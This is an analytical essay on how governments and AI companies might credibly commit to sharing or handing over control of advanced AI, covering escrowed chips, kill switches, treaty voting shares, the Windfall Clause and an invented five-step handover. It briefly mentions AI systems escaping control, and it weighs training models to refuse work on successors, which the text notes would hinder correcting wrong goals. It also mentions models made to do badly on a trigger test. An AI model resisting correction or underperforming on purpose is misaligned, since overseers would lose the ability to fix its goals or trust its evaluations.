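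Sunk costs are poor evidence of sincerity when AI dominance is at stake, because a bluffer has more reason to pay them than a sincere government does. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 10, and dominance would be worth another 50 to an aggressive government but nothing extra to a sincere one. The sincere government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 60, because avoiding the war also lets it collect the 50 later. It will therefore match anything the sincere government is willing to pay, and the rival learns nothing from the payment. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since both governments owe them whatever they do with their power.

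Tying hands can work because the government is penalized only if it breaks its promise. In the same example, a penalty of 60 would stop even the aggressive government from exploiting its dominance. The rival could then rely on the promise even though it still couldn't tell which kind of government it faced.

The power shift problem is that the penalty for breaking a promise may not keep up with the gains from dominance. If AI makes dominance worth 500 to the aggressive government, a penalty of 60 will not deter it. The people meant to impose the penalty may also fail to do so. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. They think concern for reputation would still provide some deterrence, since a country might rather grow rich and be admired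 than rule as a tyrant, but probably not enough on its own.

The type shift problem is that a government may become more aggressive later. Suppose the rival would lose 10 by fighting a preventive war and 100 by being trampled. It will hold back only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is at most 10%. Even if it trusts the present government completely, it may think the chance is higher than 10% that a more aggressive one will take over, or that the same leaders will change as their power grows. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter the most aggressive leader who is at all likely to hold office.

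Some measures need no new technology. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow, and give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes and covert action. Patell and Guest think that each would probably be inadequate alone but that several together might reassure a rival. Some could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-designed weapons might make a rival think that the United States was about to have such weapons.

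### Deposits and automatic penalties

A country could also put something valuable in escrow with a third party, which would return it only if the country kept its promise. Patell and Guest consider escrow more promising than sunk costs because it gives the country a material reason to comply. Its rivals would not have to rely on angry voters to punish a broken promise. But escrow has three problems.

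The first problem is when to return the deposit. If the United States got it back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the owner can use without ever taking it back, such as AI chips. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after a breach.

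Another problem is how much to deposit. A sum large enough to deter an aggressive government may be more than any legislature would approve, and AI could make the same sum trivial within a few years. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects. Chips may work better than cash because they become more valuable as AI does, but not if the owner has plenty more at home.

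A very powerful country might also take the deposit back by force. The host could threaten to destroy it at the first sign of attack, which would force the aggressor to strike two places at once. That is harder than striking one, but it might not stop a country that already dominates the rest of the world.

A company could use a similar arrangement for a handover, for example by running its models on chips held by an independent body, which would cut off access if the company missed an agreed step. Losing access would hurt the company more as its business grew, but the arrangement would also give the independent body great power over the company, so the recipients would need a reason to trust that body too.

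Patell and Guest also discuss penalties that take effect automatically, such as cutting power to military data centres when sensors detect an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a partly automatic penalty. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A machine that cuts the power has to be very hard to fool, since an enemy could fake evidence of an American first strike to switch off America's defences.

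### Removing the option altogether

Making it impossible for the United States to trample its rivals would be surer still. One proposal is a weapon that can fire only after its owner has been attacked. Both sides would have reasons to feed it false information, and each would argue for a definition of "attack" that it knew how to fake. A weapon that disables itself when it crosses a border is simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. In either case, rivals would need to know that the United States did not also have a large arsenal of ordinary weapons.

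The other approach is to limit the AI, through its hardware or through treaty-following training. Banning it from designing weapons would not be enough, because people could still turn its discoveries in physics or biology into weapons. Banning it from all such research would give up many of AI's benefits. The limits would also have to carry over to the next model, which the current one may help build. Patell and Guest consider having each system refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same limits. But developers need to be able to change an AI system's goals if those goals turn out to be wrong, and this method would deliberately make that harder.

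Patell and Guest doubt that any of these measures would completely reassure a rival that was certain it would be trampled, but an uncertain rival needs much less reassurance. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that dominance is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The total risk is 12.5%, above the 10% at which the rival in the earlier example would attack. If restraint measures reduce the last figure to 30%, the total falls to 7.5% and the rival does not attack, even though it still has serious doubts.

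### From restraint to sharing control

The argument about sunk costs applies to a company that promises to share control. It may spend millions on public consultations and an oversight board, but a company that planned to ignore them would have at least as much reason to spend the money. Recipients learn more by asking what the company would lose if it broke its promise, and whether that loss would still matter once it was far richer.

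They usually have less power to strike first than a nuclear-armed state, but they can often turn to a government. Forethought argues that a private company is the least likely kind of AGI project to end up ruling the world, because its own government starts with far more force, can watch it and can take it over. This raises p for a company if the government notices in time and wants the promise kept. But a government that seizes the company may keep the power for itself.

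Governments have fewer such checks above them. Other countries could threaten war or withhold the equipment needed to make advanced chips unless they received a copy of the model. Forethought thinks this could preserve a balance of power, though that is less likely if the leading project already includes the countries that make the chips.

Recipients can also reduce what a controller would gain by reneging. For example, a water company gains less by threatening to cut off a town that has its own reserve. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough that it need not fear whoever gets AGI first gaining an overwhelming advantage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance.

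### When AI enforces the agreement

AI could also make promises easier to keep. An AI inspector could search a secret site, report only whether it had found a breach, and then be erased, so the owner would reveal little else. That would answer part of Vaynman and Volpe's objection, although both sides would have to trust the inspector and be sure nobody had tampered with it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using chips to assure states that another country's AI will not undermine their nuclear deterrents.

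In 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI could preserve an institution's goals far longer than people can. Human institutions drift because their members die, change their minds or disagree about what the founders meant. An AI system could keep exact copies of its original goals in many places and check its successors against them. When a new question arose, it could consult a stored copy of the system that first understood the rules. They concluded that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

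Using AGI to enforce a rule would make the commitment very credible, but it would protect a bad rule as firmly as a good one. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists AGI-enforced institutions among several developments that could have extremely persistent effects, and considers them fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes.

A sensible rule for dividing votes between countries could go wrong. Forethought warns that if votes were allocated by population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Fixing each country's share in advance would prevent this, but the shares could become very unfair as populations changed. South Africa's negotiators let their power-sharing rules expire after five years, and Chile's Congress abolished the appointed senators. An AI system that enforced the original text forever would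 have stopped both countries from correcting mistakes in it, so the writers of such a text need to decide beforehand who may change it and how.

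## Proposals for moving control of advanced AI from one holder to many

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty under which several governments would build AGI together. The treaty would be temporary, to avoid fixing major decisions too early, and permanent arrangements would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and expects many details to be wrong.

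### A treaty for building AGI together

Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries could join later. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance in making chips, so that China would be more likely to join.

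Members would stop training the most advanced models on their own. A country would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ calculations, and inspectors would check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build its models.

Countries would have votes in proportion to their ownership, and companies would have none. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that kept to the rules would share 10%, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

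The founders' separate vote is important, but Forethought includes it only in the description of the plan, not in the treaty text. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions by itself. With the separate vote, it would also need the support of at least five of the other founders. With or without the separate vote, it could block any major decision, including a change to its own 52%.

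The list of major decisions also has gaps. It includes choosing the company that builds the models but not starting a training run or appointing the project's director. The United States might argue that using a model inside the project to speed up research does not count as deploying it. A safety policy, which would need a two-thirds vote, could close some of these gaps.

To stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI existed, the nine founding countries would divide the encrypted weights among themselves, and six would have to agree to unlock them. Half the computers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches to shut down the data centres. If one country could use the switches alone, it could also threaten to do so whenever it lost a vote.

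Non-member countries would benefit if they didn't train models above the limit without permission or attack members. They could buy restricted access to the project's models at a low price and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share the 10% stake, with half divided equally among them and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, one with 1% of their combined population would own about 0.08% of the project. But members would decide by a major vote whether a country was still in good standing, and a country that lost this status would also lose its AI-related trade.

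Forethought argues that the United States might accept because it would give up little while sharing the costs and securing its supply of chips. Other countries could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or start a rival project. Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but governments might act differently if they thought AGI was close.

The permanent terms would be negotiated at a bad time for the other founders. The American lead was shrinking when Intelsat's members renegotiated, but five years after AGI, the United States might no longer need anyone else's chips or equipment. Its partners should therefore judge the temporary terms as if they might last.

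### Shares that anyone can buy

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes an alternative that needs no treaty. Companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Bostrom notes that the present situation already partly resembles this model, and offers it for comparison with other plans rather than out of strong conviction.

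The host government, probably that of the United States, would give up some of its power to take over the company. It would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. It could still regulate the company, ban a product or halt development until the company met safety standards. The founders and early investors would give up part of the profits and votes as others bought in. The transfer of control needs no trigger, because shareholders gain influence whenever they buy. The host country's courts would enforce their rights, and rich and powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

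The voting rules determine how much control moves. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has ten and a Class C share has a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A shares, while the other classes might go only to citizens of countries that accepted rules for responsible AI, with some Class C shares reserved for founders. If 90% of a company's shares are Class A, 9.9% are Class B and 0.1% are Class C, the Class C holders own a thousandth of the company but have about 35% of the votes. The founders' special share at Anthropic has a similar effect.

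Bostrom argues that wide share ownership would still be fairer than a project owned by one country. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, world share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2% of the world's people. This argument is stronger for money than for power, because votes would be much less equal than profits in a company where some shares carry a thousand votes each. The richest 1% of people also own almost half the world's wealth, so most people would have a say only if a government, pension fund or charity bought shares for them.

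Critics doubt that the host government would keep its promise. Bostrom replies that investors still trust the United States enough to buy its bonds, and that weak legal protection makes the model harder to achieve but no less desirable. But bonds are a poor comparison, because a government that defaults gains a limited sum and then finds it harder to borrow, whereas one that seized AGI might never need to borrow again.

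Bostrom suggests stronger safeguards that, unlike share ownership alone, would give other governments some effective control. The company could keep data centres and copies of its models abroad. Several countries could also each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would stop running if too few messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the centres needed at least four messages, any six countries could halt them by withholding theirs, but no country could do so alone.

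The programmer Wei Dai objects that the model rewards founders and early investors for work that made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answers that they invested under the existing rules, which do not tax people for creating such risks, and that confiscating their gains afterwards would set a bad precedent. Governments could still tax them more, for example by adding ten percentage points to the rate on incomes above $1 trillion. That would reduce the founders' wealth but not their votes.

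Others complain that the model changes too little and would not stop people from misusing AI or prevent AI systems from escaping control. Bostrom replies that governments could regulate those dangers separately, though he accepts that a pause in AI development would need a different plan. The model is practical because the people who now hold control would lose very little of it, but that also makes it weak as a handover.

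### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Competitors may be readier to share a prize before they know who will win it. In an invented example, two companies are racing to build AGI. The winner will get 100 and the loser nothing, and each company values a sum at its square root, so extra money matters less to a company that already has a lot. With an even chance of winning, a company can expect 0.5 × √100, or 5. If both agree in advance that the winner will give the loser 20, each can expect

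0.5 × √80 + 0.5 × √20 ≈ 6.7

so both gain by signing. But a company with a 90% chance of winning can expect 9 without the agreement and only 8.5 with it, so it refuses. The agreement attracts only companies whose chance of winning is below about 81%.

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose an advance agreement about profits. An AI company would sign a contract to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough could produce them. The suggested rates work like income tax bands, but depend on the company's profits as a share of everything the world produces in a year:

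| Annual profits as a share of world output | Donation from the profits in that band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company that made $5 trillion when world output was $268 trillion would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest, or about $488 billion in total.

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that the clause would have an expected cost of about $650 million for a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of such profits by 2060. That was roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor had given in 2015. They argue that directors could lawfully sign because American courts judge a decision by what it was likely to cost when the company made it. They compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Investors had valued the company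 at $100 million earlier that year, and he eventually made more than $5 billion from the options.

The same arithmetic makes the clause harder for a company to sign today. If its chance of enormous profits has risen from 1% to 20%, the expected cost of signing is twenty times as high, even before accounting for the shorter wait for those profits. Shareholders would then have much better grounds to object.

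*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models how an AI race changes when companies pledge to give away part of the winnings. Those companies are competing for a smaller prize. How much a company loses by pledging also depends on how far the chosen causes differ from its own values. A company would therefore lose least by supporting causes it already likes, but recipients would have little reason to see that as a sacrifice.

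The Windfall Clause would transfer money but not control, since the company would keep the model. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company could avoid paying through clever accounting or by breaking the contract, and say the clause probably cannot solve this problem alone.

Several companies could make a similar agreement about control, under which whichever of them first trained a model above a certain level would hand it to a joint body. The losing companies would have a strong reason to enforce the agreement, although the winner might by then be too powerful for them to do so.

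### OpenAI's two triggers

OpenAI's 2018 Charter probably comes closest to a promise by a leading developer to hand over control. It pledged to help a careful rival that came close to AGI, but this would have passed control to another developer, not to the public. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles Altman published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had a firmer trigger: Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces changes to this clause from 2019 in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to produce about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025, the companies agreed that independent experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. In February 2026,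 they said the definition and the process had not changed.

Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the arrangement. Microsoft received a licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to it would continue until 2030 regardless of technical progress. Willison concludes that the clause no longer has any effect.

The expert panel could have stopped OpenAI from announcing AGI too early, but it could not stop OpenAI and Microsoft from agreeing to drop the trigger. Nobody else had any rights under the contract. Recipients who want to rely on a trigger should therefore make sure that nobody can change it without their consent.

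### Limits first, and perhaps a joint project later

Recent proposals from AI companies would mostly limit what developers may do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies, along with speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These measures would make broken promises easier to notice, but the company would still hold the model.

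*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much larger sacrifice. The United States, China and other countries would ban training above a strict threshold, consolidate their AI chips and let others verify how the chips were used. Governments and companies would give up the ability to build stronger models without transferring it to anyone else.

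*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how such limits might end. One possible condition is the creation of a joint global project, which could develop AI more slowly and remain under restrictions set by the member countries. But the project could become much more powerful than any single member. If the agreement required a particular country to join before the limits could end, that country could keep them in force by staying out.

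Starting with limits helps a later handover because, if the leading country's strength has stopped growing, a power shift is less likely to undo its promise to share. The difficulty is getting the leader to accept the limits.

### An invented handover in five steps

As an invented example, suppose a company with the world's leading model promises to pass control to a nine-member council over four years. The members are six governments, including the company's home government, and three public representatives chosen by an international citizens' assembly. The council acts when six members agree. In return, the company keeps a permanent share of the profits, worth 40% of what full control would bring it.

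| Step | What passes to the council | What the company could still do alone | Who would notice a breach | Who could respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | Full access for inspectors, and money to hire engineers | Everything, including ending the agreement | The inspectors | Courts in the company's home country |
| 2. End of year one | A veto over the release of new models | Train models and use them internally | Inspectors and customers | Courts, and the six governments, which could ban its products |
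| 3. End of year two | 90% of the company's computers, spread across the six countries | Run its models on the other 10% | Inspectors and data-centre staff | Each government, by switching off the machines on its territory |
| 4. End of year three | The research teams, and a new model trained at the council's sites under a split key | Run older models and try to rebuild | The council's own staff | The council, which could carry on without the company |
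| 5. End of year four | The right to appoint the company's board, and its patents and trademarks | Bid for contracts and sue the council | Anyone who reads the public records | The council and the courts |

From step 4 on, the company can no longer practically take back control. Before then, it has the researchers who know the model best and a copy of its latest version, so it could break the agreement, rent more computers and carry on. After step 4, it would have to hire a new team and train a new model with a tenth of its former computers, while the council's model kept improving.

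The council gains effective control a year before it gets the legal right to appoint the board. At the desalination plant, the legal right came first. The council's engineers work beside the company's researchers for three years before they have to manage without the company. They may need that experience sooner, because the researchers can quit even if the company transfers their contracts.

The promise looks credible at first. Suppose full control is worth $10 billion a year to the company. Keeping its word means giving up $6 billion a year, which is worth $60 billion today if d is again 0.9. After step 2, a ban on its products in the six countries would cost it $100 billion, and the company thinks there is an 80% chance that the governments would impose one if it broke its promise. The expected punishment is therefore $80 billion, so the company does better by keeping its promise.

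### If a much stronger model arrives in year two

Eighteen months into the plan, the company trains a model so capable that full control is now worth $100 billion a year. It would gain $600 billion by reneging, while the expected punishment is still $80 billion. A sales ban might hurt the company more than before if it made all its money by selling access to the new model, but the ban would not stop it from using the model itself, for example to trade on financial markets or design new products.

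The council can veto the model's release, so the company keeps the model private and uses it to speed up its own research. This doesn't break the agreement yet, because such research is still allowed after step 2. The inspectors can see this but have no power to stop it.

When step 3 falls due, the company says that the new model is too dangerous to move to data centres in six countries and asks for another year. The claim could be true, but the council's engineers do not yet know enough to judge. Four members support the delay because they hope for early access to the model. The other five cannot act without a sixth vote. The company's home government could still intervene, but it may prefer to keep the strongest model under its own jurisdiction. By the end of the year, the company has an even stronger model and no longer needs the council's permission to sell anything.

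The plan would be safer if the computers moved first, while control was still worth $10 billion a year. Suppose any member government could switch off the machines on its own territory after a breach, without waiting for a vote, and the company could not rent others. If the value of control is proportional to computing power, a company that reneged and lost those machines would keep 10% of the value, compared with 40% if it kept its word. It would have no reason to renege as long as the chance of a shutdown was at least two-thirds. That threshold would be the same whether control was worth $10 billion or $100 billion.

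The home government might take the company's side and leave its own machines running. If that government held a quarter of the machines that moved, the company would keep 32.5% of the value after a breach. The chance that the other five governments would all switch theirs off would then have to be about 89%.

The agreement could also bring step 3 forward whenever a model passed a certain test, and forbid the company to use that model until the computers had moved. But this would give the company a reason to make its models do badly on the test. A cap on the computing power the company could use for training before step 3 would be easier to check, though like any such cap it would weaken over time.
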